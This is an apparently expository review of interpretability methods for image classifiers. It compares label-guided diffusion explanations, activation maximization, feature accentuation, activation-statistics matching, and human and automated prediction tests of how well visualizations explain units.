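Pennisi and colleagues use the sum to decide whether a unit is core or spurious for a class. They reason that a unit in a late layer usually contributes to several classes, so an image made from its activation alone may show an object from the wrong class. Suppose a stripe detector contributes to both "zebra" and "tiger", and its images show tigers. An automatic check would find no zebras and wrongly classify stripes as spurious for "zebra". Adding the label score steers the images towards the intended class.

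The check uses a detector to look for the object named by the class and draw a box around it, then a segmentation model to mark the object's pixels inside the box. Let r be the marked share of the whole image. The method averages r over ten generated images and classifies the unit as core if the average reaches a threshold δ, and as spurious otherwise.

The label score seems to guarantee that the object appears, which would make every unit core. Pennisi and colleagues reply that a spurious feature is enough by itself to make the network predict the class, so the generator doesn't need to add the object. The Salient ImageNet annotations don't establish that a spurious feature is enough. They count a feature as spurious if it contributes to the class without being part of the object, and a feature can contribute without being sufficient.

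A toy classifier shows how the sum can go wrong. Suppose the logit for "dog sled" is the activation of a snow unit plus that of a sled unit, and the only other class has a fixed logit of 4. We want to explain the snow unit.

| Image | Snow unit | Sled unit | log p(dog sled) | Sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 5 | 0 | −0.31 | 4.69 |
| Snow and a sled | 5 | 4 | −0.01 | 4.99 |
| A sled | 0 | 4 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

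The snow unit responds equally to the first two images, but the sum is higher for the one with the sled. A viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects sleds in snow. If the sled is large enough, the segmentation rule will classify snow as a core feature. The rule can also miss a core feature of a small object, such as a snorkel, if there are too few marked pixels to reach the threshold.

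The sum is also unweighted, so the label's influence on it depends on the scale of the unit's activation. Raising the class probability from 1% to 99% adds about 4.6 to the sum, which is large for a unit whose activation never exceeds 1 but small for one that reaches 50.

Pennisi and colleagues tested the rule on 90 Salient ImageNet classes, 15 for each possible number of spurious features from zero to five. For animate objects, agreement with the human annotations exceeded 80% in classes where all five features were core or all five were spurious. Agreement was also high for inanimate objects. In classes with both core and spurious features, which make up two-thirds of the sample, agreement fell to about 50%.

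That is a bad result for the sum as an explanation of units, because a fair coin would agree with the annotations half the time. Only the mixed classes require the rule to distinguish one unit from another. Where all five units have the same annotation, a rule that ignored the units and looked only at images made for the class could score just as well.

Pennisi and colleagues blame the annotations, since heatmaps often cover several things at once. They have some evidence from 100 graduate students, who rated how closely explanation images resembled the highlighted parts of real photographs. DiffExplainer's images averaged 3.08 out of 5, while the feature attacks shown to the original workers averaged 2.40. One wrong annotation would also turn a uniform class into a mixed one, so errors should be more common among the mixed classes. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* found that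 spurious annotations were less reliable, with workers confirming that heatmaps on further images highlighted the same visual attribute for 96% of core features but only 87% of spurious ones. Still, errors on that scale would hardly bring a good rule down to 50%. Applying the rule to images made from the label alone would show how much the unit's activation adds.

A sounder way to use the sum is to generate a second set of images with the same label score but without the activation term, and to treat the difference between the sets as evidence about the unit. In the toy example, both sets would tend to contain sleds, but snow would be more common in the set generated with the activation term.

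### From embeddings to words

DiffExplainer's optimised prompts are strings of numbers that nobody can read. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, replaced them with ordinary words, so that the method yields a description as well as a picture. It works like this:

1. The prompt starts as a sentence with blanks, such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___".
2. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, predicts a word for each blank. A learned vector placed before the sentence influences its predictions, and this vector is the only thing that DEXTER trains.
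3. A technique called the Gumbel-softmax selects one word per blank while still letting gradients through. A lookup matrix translates the words into the vocabulary of the text encoder used by Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model.
4. Stable Diffusion generates an image, the classifier processes it, and the gradient of the loss travels back through the whole chain to the learned vector.

The loss for a neuron with output n is

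- −n for a feature neuron in a hidden layer
- −log n for a class neuron, where n is the class probability

Minimising the loss therefore maximises either s(x) or log p(c|x). The gradient that reaches the vector is very weak, so DEXTER also records which word has had the best average score in each blank and trains the vector to make BERT, which stays frozen, predict that word. With multi-word prompts, the classifier assigned 75% of the generated images to the target class when this extra training signal was used, compared with 12% without it. Prompts that only name the class are also a strong baseline.

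Zhou and colleagues cite DiffExplainer and DEXTER as examples of task injection. The description fits DiffExplainer's sum exactly. It fits DEXTER less well, because DEXTER's loss for a feature neuron contains no label. DEXTER sums the loss over whichever neurons the user selects, so a run can mix feature neurons and class outputs, but its best-known results target a class output and are not presented as explanations of a hidden unit.

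### Finding and correcting a bias

Supporters of label-guided images can cite practical results, including a test on two datasets with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. An ordinary classifier does well on average but badly on the rare combinations, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

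DEXTER first finds four words that describe images the classifier assigns to each class. For landbirds they were "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and for waterbirds "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor". For blond hair they were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl", none of which is about hair. CLIP then compares the words with the training photographs. A landbird photograph closer to the waterbird words goes into the group of unusual landbirds. The researchers then train a new classifier with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which concentrates on the group with the highest error.

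The main competing methods, B2T and LADDER, find biases using text about the dataset's own images. The newer *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) needs less access than any of these methods, because it uses only the classifier's output probabilities and no weights, gradients or hidden activations. One language model suggests how to change the prompt based on whether the class probability rose or fell, and another rewrites the prompt.

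| Method | CelebA worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7% | 62.6% |
| DRO with the true groups | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| B2T | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| LADDER | 89.2% | 92.4% |
| DEXTER | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| UNBOX | 90.0% | 88.6% |

DEXTER has the best CelebA result, but it leads B2T by only 0.9 points, which equals B2T's reported margin of error. On Waterbirds, LADDER is 1.9 points ahead of DEXTER. Only DEXTER's search for words is data-free. Its later steps use the training photographs and their labels, although the DEXTER paper describes the method as data-free.

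The words clearly capture something useful about what the classifiers learned, but DEXTER found them by maximising class outputs, so they provide no information about hidden units. UNBOX has no access to hidden units, yet it comes within two points of DEXTER on both datasets. Auditing a classifier for this kind of bias may therefore not require explaining its units.

UNBOX also found shortcuts in ImageNet classifiers. A ResNet-50 often classified images of water, waves or marine animals as "snorkel", and a vision transformer classified typing scenes as "space bar" whether or not the key was visible. The method works less well when the evidence is hard to put into words. For "howler monkey", where many training photographs contain dense foliage, it did not converge on a description. It is also slow, taking about four hours on two H100 chips for a full run of 1,000 steps.

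One of UNBOX's main measures is how closely its descriptions match the class name. On ResNet-50, UNBOX scored 0.64 and DEXTER scored 0.47. Matching the class name is an odd way to judge a tool for finding biases, because an accurate description of a biased classifier should differ from the class name. In the UNBOX paper, Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may reflect a real bias in the model. A high score therefore isn't straightforward evidence of a good explanation either.

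### Bias reports and the people who judged them

DEXTER can also write a report on a classifier. To test this, researchers trained two networks on FairFaces, a dataset of faces, to distinguish people aged 20–29 from people aged 50–59. One network's training data was balanced, while the other's had too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. For each class, DEXTER generated 50 images that the network assigned to that class. A language model captioned the images, and a second copy of the model used the captions to write a report on possible biases.

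The reports mentioned the planted biases, but also others. The report on the biased network's younger class begins with skin tone and idealised facial features before noting a "slight focus" on men. The report on the older class correctly mentions the predominance of women, alongside lighter skin and a youthful appearance. An auditor who didn't already know which bias the researchers had introduced would have had trouble picking it out.

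Carnemolla and colleagues also used DEXTER's captioning and writing steps to make reports from the real training images. These had an average similarity of 0.90 to DEXTER's own reports, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Some of that similarity probably comes from the shared instructions and format, which would make even unrelated reports look alike. Stronger evidence comes from adding visual cues from DEXTER's ImageNet reports to prompts, which raised the share of images that the classifier assigned to the target class by an average of 16 percentage points. This supports the claim that the cues affect the classifier's output.

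One hundred Mechanical Turk workers rated the four reports on the face classifiers at 4.01 out of 5 on average. The researchers had told them whether the training data contained a gender bias, so the workers were judging whether a report fit a known answer, and their ratings don't measure whether it would help someone discover a bias they didn't already know about.

The same workers compared images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with the regions a heatmap highlighted in real photographs. They more often saw shared meaning or context in DEXTER's images, and shared shape, texture or colour in DiffExplainer's. They chose "none" less often for DEXTER. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032), but it only concerns resemblance to the highlighted regions. If a unit responds to a texture, an image with that texture might explain it better than an image with the right kind of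 scene.

### Checking the label afterwards

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023), an earlier method, shows that researchers can study a unit's role in a decision without putting the label in the objective. It can maximise any differentiable score by backpropagating through the entire generation process of a diffusion model to optimise the initial noise and the text conditioning at every denoising step.

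For some questions, that score should be based on the output. Augustin and colleagues compare two classifiers, f and g, by maximising p_f(y|x) − p_g(y|x), which produces images that f assigns to class y and g doesn't. When they compared a CLIP classifier with a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet, this produced waffles that CLIP classified as "waffle iron" and stone bridges that it classified as "steel arch bridge". They then found real photographs in a large web collection that caused the same errors. CLIP also misclassified 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges. The padlock image needs a similar follow-up to show whether its failure also happens in practice.

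For a hidden neuron, DiG-IN maximises only the activation. Its most useful variant starts from a real photograph and raises or lowers the activation, while a penalty keeps the main object nearly unchanged. Augustin and colleagues applied this to neurons that Salient ImageNet lists as spurious. Raising one neuron's activation in a photograph of a fiddler crab added sand, and lowering it removed the sand. These edits sharply changed the network's confidence in "fiddler crab" but hardly changed the crab itself.

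They also measured how much of each neuron's activation heatmap lay outside the main object in the edited images. The share was 0.77 to 0.86 for four spurious neurons and 0.31 to 0.50 for four core neurons. The sample is small, and the penalty pushes changes into the background for both kinds of neuron, but the gap supports the human annotations.

A tougher test checks for harmful spurious features, which can trigger a class when its object is absent. It uses a combination of last-layer neurons, weighted by their contribution to one class, instead of a single neuron. Augustin and colleagues edited pictures of a fireboat and an alligator to increase a component associated with "great white shark". The surface of the water changed but no shark appeared, and the network classified both pictures as great white sharks. This directly tests the assumption behind DiffExplainer's segmentation rule,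 that a spurious feature is enough by itself to trigger a class.

The fiddler crab experiment avoids the problem with the sum because the label score had no influence on what the generator added. Any added sand is there because it raises the neuron's activation or because the diffusion model tends to draw it. The change in class confidence is then a separate finding. It still doesn't prove that this neuron caused the change, since the new sand may also activate other neurons that contribute to "fiddler crab". In the last hidden layer, the neuron's own share is easy to calculate by multiplying the change in its activation by its weight for the class. For a unit in an earlier layer, researchers have to change its value inside the network and observe the effect on the output.

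## The case that high activation is not enough

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Don't trust your eyes* that a generated image that strongly activates a unit doesn't necessarily show how the unit treats ordinary photographs. People who generate these images usually assume that it does, whether or not they add a label. But a unit combines signals from many earlier units, and different combinations can produce the same activation, so a synthetic image might excite the unit through a combination that photographs rarely produce.

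Under one definition, a visualization method is unreliable if someone could change a unit's visualizations without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. Anyone with full access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while it processes photographs almost as before. Most networks haven't been tampered with, though, so it matters more whether visualizations also mislead in ordinary networks.

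### Comparing generated images with photographs, layer by layer

Suppose a generated image explains how the "cat" output responds to photographs of cats. It should then activate roughly the same units on the way to that output as the photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet:

1. They picked ten ImageNet classes at random and generated ten images for each class's output unit by activation maximization. For comparison, they took photographs that the network classifies correctly.
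2. They ran all the images through the network and recorded the activations at its 138 layers and sublayers.
3. For a pair of images at one layer, they computed the Spearman correlation. This ranks each image's activations from weakest to strongest and then correlates the two sets of ranks. Using ranks removes differences in overall scale, which helps because generated images usually produce much larger activations than photographs.
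4. They averaged the correlations over three kinds of pair: photographs of the same class (r_same), photographs of different classes (r_diff), and a generated image with a photograph of its class (r_gen).
5. They rescaled the result for each layer:

similarity = (r_gen − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

The score is 1 if the generated image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of some other class do.

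The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. In many of the middle layers, activations for photographs of cats were no more similar to those for generated cat images than to those for photographs of pizza. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same pattern. The late rise is weak evidence that the network processes photographs and generated images in the same way, because the generated images were optimised for the final layer and should produce similar activations there regardless of how earlier layers processed them.

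The middle layers matter most to the argument. In an early layer, two photographs of cats may be little more similar than photographs of a cat and an aeroplane, because their edges and colours fall in different places. If r_same is 0.22 and r_diff is 0.20, a change of 0.01 in r_gen moves the score by half the scale. Geirhos and colleagues leave out the few layers where the baselines differ by less than 0.01, and they accept that a good visualization could have unusual low-level features. They are less willing to excuse a mismatch in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects.

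Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the generated images failed simply because they look so unlike the network's training data. They recomputed the baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer dataset with the same classes as ImageNet, and from NINCO, which contains only objects outside those classes. Photographs of the same class in these datasets still resembled one another far more than generated images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

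That rules out a mild version of the objection. But the control compares unfamiliar photographs with each other, whereas the main test compares a generated image with an ordinary photograph. A closer control would compare drawings of cats with photographs of cats. If the drawings also scored near 0, the generated images' failure might come more from their style than from an abnormal route to "cat". The check also covers only one network, and others may give different results.

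### What the label contributes to the check

Geirhos and colleagues chose output units because we already know what those units should respond to. A generated image therefore has to resemble photographs selected by class label, so the check partly tests label alignment. Images of cats made from the label alone would probably pass easily, even though they show nothing about the network.

The paper gives a similar example in which every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds to the grass alone. Realistic images of cows on grass would pass the check, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat passing as necessary for trust but not sufficient. They recommend using visualizations to explore a network and form hypotheses, and other methods to confirm those hypotheses.

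The result doesn't support adding a label score either. The failed images were optimised for the class's own output, so their optimisation already used a label. A log-softmax score would also have penalised rival classes, but it too acts on the network's final output and doesn't directly require normal activations in the middle layers.

### Starting from a photograph

One way to keep an image on a natural route is to begin with an image that is already on one. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that starts with a photograph x₀ and exaggerates whatever in it excites the unit. It maximises

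s(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where h(x) is the vector of activations in an early layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the method applies the same random crops to both images before comparing them. When the researchers penalised pixel differences instead, faint patterns spread across the background. When they used a late layer, the method added distorted features that weren't in the photograph. An early layer confined most changes to the parts of the photograph that mattered to the unit.

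This method did well on the path check. The researchers accentuated 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes, pushing each towards its own class, at each of five values of λ. They used Pearson correlation and excluded comparisons between an accentuated image and its own starting photograph. At moderate values of λ, the accentuated images correlated more with photographs of their class than those photographs did with one another. With λ at 0, the images became more like ordinary feature visualizations, so starting from a photograph isn't enough without the penalty.

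On the scale that Geirhos and colleagues use, a result like this would exceed 1, which only means that the images are very typical of their class. If half the variance in each photograph's activations comes from a pattern shared by the whole class and half is specific to the photograph, two photographs correlate at 0.5. An image with only the shared pattern correlates with each of them at √0.5, or about 0.71.

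The success is also less surprising than it looks, because an unaltered photograph of the right class would score about 1 by definition. The method starts with a passing score and has to avoid losing it. The experiment covers only class outputs, so it can't show that accentuation works the same way for a hidden unit.

A high activation after accentuation doesn't prove that the starting photograph contained the feature. The researchers took a photograph of an iguana and accentuated the classes that the network ranked least likely, including "school bus". The photograph changed so much that a viewer might have concluded that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. The researchers therefore recommend a mask that shows the changes only where the feature is strong compared with its strength in other natural images. They also warn that the penalty for departing from the photograph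 may hide spurious features, because revealing these can require larger changes.

For hidden units, the evidence comes from an experiment with human participants. The researchers chose 50 units in a middle layer of Inception-V1 and, for each, a photograph that activated it but that the network represented very differently from the unit's top photograph. Participants then picked which of two new images activated the unit more. They were right 58.4% of the time with an accentuated image, 55.9% with the top photograph and 50.3% with no explanation. The gain is small, and choosing unusual photographs favoured explanations tailored to each one.

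### Matching the statistics of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) looks for an image that produces a similar spread of activations inside the network to a set of reference images, instead of maximising the activation. For a class output, the references are 50 random training photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 patches, each from a different photograph, that activate it most.

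For every channel in a few chosen layers, VITAL lists a reference image's activations at all positions and sorts them by size. It averages the sorted lists over the references, then starts from noise and adjusts the generated image until its sorted lists match the averages. Take a channel with four positions and two references with activations (9, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 7, 0, 1). Sorting and averaging these lists gives (0, 0, 1, 8). A generated image with activations (1, 0, 8, 0) matches perfectly, because sorting ignores position. An image with activations (8, 8, 8, 8) incurs a large penalty, which discourages the repeated textures common in ordinary feature visualizations.

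The references may share things that the unit ignores. Patches that activate a beak detector often include grass, and simple matching would copy the grass into the explanation. For hidden units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributes to the unit. It gets the scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the unit and divides credit for its activation among earlier activations.

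Görgün and colleagues usually leave relevance out when they visualise a class. When they added it for the mushroom class "agaric", the image concentrated on the cap, whereas the image made without it showed more of the mushroom. They describe this as a trade-off between making an image easy for people to understand and being faithful to what the model uses.

A label can also affect an explanation through the choice of reference photographs. VITAL's objective for a class contains no label score, but VITAL uses the label to select them. The resulting picture can include anything typical of those photographs, whether or not the class output depends on it. This problem doesn't arise for hidden units, because VITAL selects their references by the unit's own activation.

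No one has applied the path check to VITAL. Görgün and colleagues evaluate it in other ways, including classification accuracy and human ratings. A good result on the check would need careful interpretation, because VITAL directly optimises the kind of activations that the check compares. The result would be only partly circular, since the check takes account of position and VITAL doesn't. A fair test would use new photographs and layers that VITAL did not match.

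### How to check a hidden unit

Hidden units have no class to supply the reference photographs, but photographs that strongly activate the unit can replace them. A version of the check for hidden units could work like this:

1. Collect photographs that strongly activate the unit, from several classes if possible, and crop them to the region responsible. Don't reuse images that helped to generate the explanation.
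2. If the photographs fall into unrelated groups, test each group separately. Otherwise r_same will include many pairs with nothing relevant in common. Görgün and colleagues use clustering to make separate images for channels like this, including one that responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies.
3. Compute r_same from pairs of these photographs. For r_diff, replace one photograph in each pair with another of the same class that leaves the unit inactive.
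4. Generate images that activate the unit about as strongly as the photographs do, and compare them with the photographs to get r_gen.
5. Use only the layers that feed into the unit, because later layers can't affect its activation. Then rescale as before.

The replacement in step 3 removes much of the label's influence. If most of the photographs that strongly activate a mesh detector show fences, any picture of a fence would score well against a baseline of random photographs. With the replacement, the baseline contains fences too, so a generated image must have more in common with the activating photographs than their class to score well. To test the procedure itself, a researcher can score new photographs that strongly activate the unit, which should get about 1.

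Narrow features will still be hard to test. Photographs that share a mesh texture may have little else in common, so r_same could be barely higher than r_diff and the score would be very noisy. Weighting the activations by relevance, as VITAL does, would reduce the influence of everything the unit doesn't respond to, but the result would then depend partly on how accurate the relevance scores are.

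### What the extremes reveal about a unit

An image that passed every check would still be a limited guide to how the unit responds to other images. Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function f that assigns each image an activation between 0 and 1. They suppose that a perfect optimiser finds the images with the highest and lowest activations, and ask how well a viewer who knows both images and their activations can predict the activation of another image.

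A viewer who always guesses the midpoint between a unit's lowest and highest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the main theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any rule and any unit, there is another function with exactly the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

A pair of invented units shows why. Let the input be the contrast of a striped pattern, from 0 to 1:

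| Contrast | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 1 |

Unit A responds strongly only to bold stripes, while unit B responds almost fully to moderate ones. Both respond least to the image with no stripes and most to the image with full contrast. Any single prediction for both units at contrast 0.5 will be wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them. The published proof uses functions that are completely flat where these units' responses are nearly flat, which raises the minimum error to exactly half the range.

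A viewer can't even tell whether the activation at contrast 0.5 is closer to the unit's maximum or its minimum. A second theorem shows that this problem is general too. Knowing more about the function often doesn't help:

| What the viewer knows about the function | Can they always predict f(x) to any chosen accuracy? | Can they always tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
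| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that minimises a standard training loss | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is made of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex, so it never curves downwards | No | No |
| It is linear with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear with one input | Yes | Yes |
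| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means there is no guarantee, but some functions in those rows are still predictable. Partial knowledge can narrow the possibilities. If the slope in the stripe example could never exceed 1.2, the activation at contrast 0.5 would have to be between 0.4 and 0.6. For convex functions, the error the proof establishes falls from half the range to a quarter.

The theorems describe the worst case, not how often training produces units as different as A and B with the same extremes. Geirhos and colleagues leave that as an open problem, but they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, which a network could easily learn. They also acknowledge that people can use visualizations to predict the behavior of some real units better than chance. This is consistent with the theorems, because people's assumptions may happen to fit those units.

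If the theory matters in practice, units that behave more linearly should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1, using interpretability scores that some of them had helped collect in an earlier experiment with human participants. They started from photographs that strongly activated each unit and measured how sharply the gradient turned during optimisation. Units with less turning in the first few steps were easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the relationship weakened when they included later steps and another measure of linearity showed no relationship with interpretability.

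### Sampling a whole distribution

The theorems don't apply directly to a method that produces a whole distribution of images. EnergyDPS, the guided diffusion method of Zhou and colleagues, aims to sample from q_β(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x)), where p is the distribution of natural images. Rearranging this formula for two images x and x′ gives

s(x) − s(x′) = (1/β) [log(q_β(x)/p(x)) − log(q_β(x′)/p(x′))]

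Someone who knew p, β and q_β exactly could therefore calculate the difference in activation between any two natural images. These differences determine the unit's response to natural images up to an additive constant, which is much more than its extremes reveal.

Even a few sampled images can give a viewer a good chance of telling apart two units that share the same maximum and minimum. Suppose all contrasts are equally common in nature and β is 5. About 89% of the images sampled for unit A have a contrast above 0.75, compared with 42% for unit B. In a set of four images, all four would be above 0.75 about 63% of the time for A and 3% of the time for B.

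Real photographs vary in far more ways than contrast, and viewers see only a few pictures, without knowing the underlying probabilities. As Geirhos and colleagues note, two functions can share the same five or ten top images and still behave very differently on nearby images, so a small sample brings back much of the original problem. Strong guidance makes this worse because it produces images nearly all from the top of the unit's range. Generating sets of images at several activation levels shows more of the unit's behavior, as it did for Zhou and colleagues' tennis-ball feature.

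Sampling more images also doesn't show that they activate the unit in the normal way. Zhou and colleagues evaluate EnergyDPS by activation, image quality and raters' judgments, and don't report a path check. The method's diffusion model should help by keeping images close to photographs, but a realistic image could still excite a unit through an unusual combination of earlier activations. Testing this would require the hidden-unit version of the check, because DINOv3 has no class outputs.

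## The case for testing explanations by prediction

Some researchers judge an explanation only by how well it helps people predict the unit's response to new images. They apply this test whether the picture was made with a label score or from the activation alone.

Testing an explanation by prediction doesn't require knowing the right explanation in advance, because the predictions can be checked against the network's actual responses. The theorems of Geirhos and colleagues show that extreme images can't guarantee good predictions, but they don't establish how well people predict the responses of real units.

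### Synthetic images against photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on hidden units. They tested channels of Inception-V1, averaging each channel's activation over all positions. For each channel, a participant saw nine reference images that activated it strongly, nine that activated it least, and two new photographs from ImageNet. One new photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom, and the participant had to pick the one that activated the channel more. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with the method of Olah and colleagues (2017).

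Ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as references, 82% with synthetic images, and close to chance (50%) with no references. A second experiment, which added laypeople, gave the same ordering. With nine references of each kind, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. With a single strongly activating image, it was 73% and 64%. Experts did no better than laypeople.

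This was an awkward result for feature visualization, since the researchers had included photographs only as a baseline. There are a few plausible reasons for it:

- The new images were photographs from the same extremes as the reference photographs, so participants could match like with like. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that people mostly want to know how units behave on natural images.
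- The synthetic images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, so they showed behaviour outside the range that participants had to predict. Stopping the optimisation at natural levels didn't help, because the images then hardly showed anything meaningful.
- Some sets of synthetic images had no theme that participants could name, and a few participants found them exhausting to interpret.

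The experiment covers one visualization method with a weak image prior. Images from a guided diffusion model look much more like photographs and might do better.

### Covering part of one photograph

Supporters of synthetic images could still argue that photographs win only on an easy task, and that an optimised image better isolates what causes a unit's response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch over part of it. They placed the patch where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more.

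Crowd workers scored 60% with no reference images, 67% with synthetic images, and 66–67% with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the important region. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher. A rule that ignores the channel and picks the copy whose main object is less covered scored 63%. All the reference images, including the synthetic ones, therefore gave people very little causal insight.

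The photographs' lead also disappeared. The use of crowd workers doesn't explain this, because photographs still led by 84% to 65% when Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the older two-photograph test on the same platform. The patch task is harder in several ways, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause. One likely reason is that reference photographs mainly help people recognise a kind of object or scene, which doesn't help when both options show the same kind.

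### How a label can pass the test

That possibility matters for the dispute over label scores. If an explanation tells people only which class tends to activate a unit, they may predict well without knowing what the unit detects. Take an invented unit that responds to wire mesh, and four photographs:

| Photograph | Class | Wire mesh | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hen | Yes | 9 |
| B | Hen | No | 1 |
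| C | Rabbit | Yes | 9 |
| D | Rabbit | No | 1 |

One viewer has seen a picture of wire mesh. Another has seen a picture of a hen in a farmyard, made from the word "hen" without consulting the network. Each picks the photograph that better matches their picture:

| Pair | Viewer who saw mesh | Viewer who saw a hen |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | Right | Right |
| C and B | Right | Wrong |
| A and B | Right | Guesses |
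| C and D | Right | Guesses |

If pairs like A and D were as common as pairs like C and B, the hen picture would not help the second viewer. But a test that takes the strongest and weakest photographs from a large collection can easily produce far more pairs like A and D. If eight in ten of the unit's strongest photographs show hens and almost none of its weakest do, the second viewer is right in about 90% of trials (80% by spotting the hen, plus half of the remaining 20% by guessing). The hen picture contains no information about the unit, yet it gives the viewer close to the accuracy that Borowski and colleagues reported for photographs.

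Using pairs from a single class removes this shortcut. The hen picture gives no reason to choose A over B, so accuracy with it falls to 50%, while the mesh picture still leads to the right answer.

Borowski and colleagues chose their pairs by activation, with no rule about class. Among the channels that everyone got right, they mention contrasts such as dogs against humans and food against cats, which a viewer can solve from a broad category. However, in the patch experiment, which used some of the same channels, the reference photographs rarely had the same ImageNet label as the photograph under test, so guessing the exact class would seldom have helped with these channels. Viewers could still have benefited from guessing a broader category such as "some kind of dog", since ImageNet divides dogs into many breeds.

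The patch experiment comes closest to a same-class test because both options are copies of one photograph. It is stricter than a pair like A and B because the options are identical outside the patches. Two different photographs of one class would be closer to ordinary use, but they can differ in other ways. For example, the hens behind mesh might also be indoors, in which case a picture of a barn would do well on the test.

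Same-class pairs don't work for every unit. If a unit responds fully to every hen and to nothing else, all hen photographs activate it equally, so there is no difference between them to predict. But the label "hen" is a good explanation of such a unit.

The references need to be chosen as carefully as the test images. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the two-photograph test but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about the unit. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out whichever option resembled the weakly activating references. Using these scores as baselines changes the comparison between the models. The ResNet-50 looked more interpretable in the original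 data, at 83% against 80%, but the transformer is further above its baseline.

None of these experiments compared images generated with and without a label score. A fair comparison would draw both the test pairs and the weakly activating references from the same class, and would include pictures made from the class name alone. If the class-name pictures score above 50%, the test still allows a shortcut.

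### Replacing the participants with a similarity model

Human tests are expensive, which limits how many units anyone can check. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested nine models in a large human study that still covered only 767 units. It found that neither larger models nor larger datasets made units easier to interpret.

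In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the two-photograph test. They use DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgments of how similar two images are:

1. Take a new image q and compute its average similarity to the strongly activating references, then to the weakly activating ones. Subtract the second from the first to get Δ(q).
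2. Do this for both new images, q⁺ (high activation) and q⁻ (low activation).
3. Convert the difference into a probability of choosing correctly, p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]), where σ is the logistic function and α sets how confident the choices are.
4. Average p over 20 pairs to get the unit's machine interpretability score.

The researchers fitted only one parameter, α, using 5% of the units with human data. The score's correlation with the human data is 0.80 across units, where noise in that data would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82, and 0.98 across models. The researchers also used the score to predict the easiest and hardest untested units in two networks, and new participants found the first group much easier.

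They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Model averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to have less interpretable units (a correlation of −0.54), and units in deeper and wider layers tended to score higher. During one ResNet-50's training, the score rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch and then fell as accuracy improved. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones.

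That network's units scored above chance even before training, apparently because many of them responded to colour. So a high score means that a unit is easy to predict, but the unit may not have learned anything useful.

The automated test also has the label problem. It selects pairs by activation alone, and DreamSim compares whole images, so it will rate two photographs of hens as similar whether or not the unit responds to hens. This doesn't show up in the human data, because people took the same test with the same kind of pairs. Restricting the pairs to one class would take almost no extra computation, since the method already has the activations and similarities for the whole dataset.

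### Prediction tests for SAE features

The same score gives mixed evidence on whether SAE features are easier to predict than ordinary units. In one GoogLeNet layer, the original channels already averaged 0.91, and SAE features scored about the same. In a less interpretable ResNet-50 layer, the average rose from 0.85 to as much as 0.92 with an SAE that had ten times as many units.

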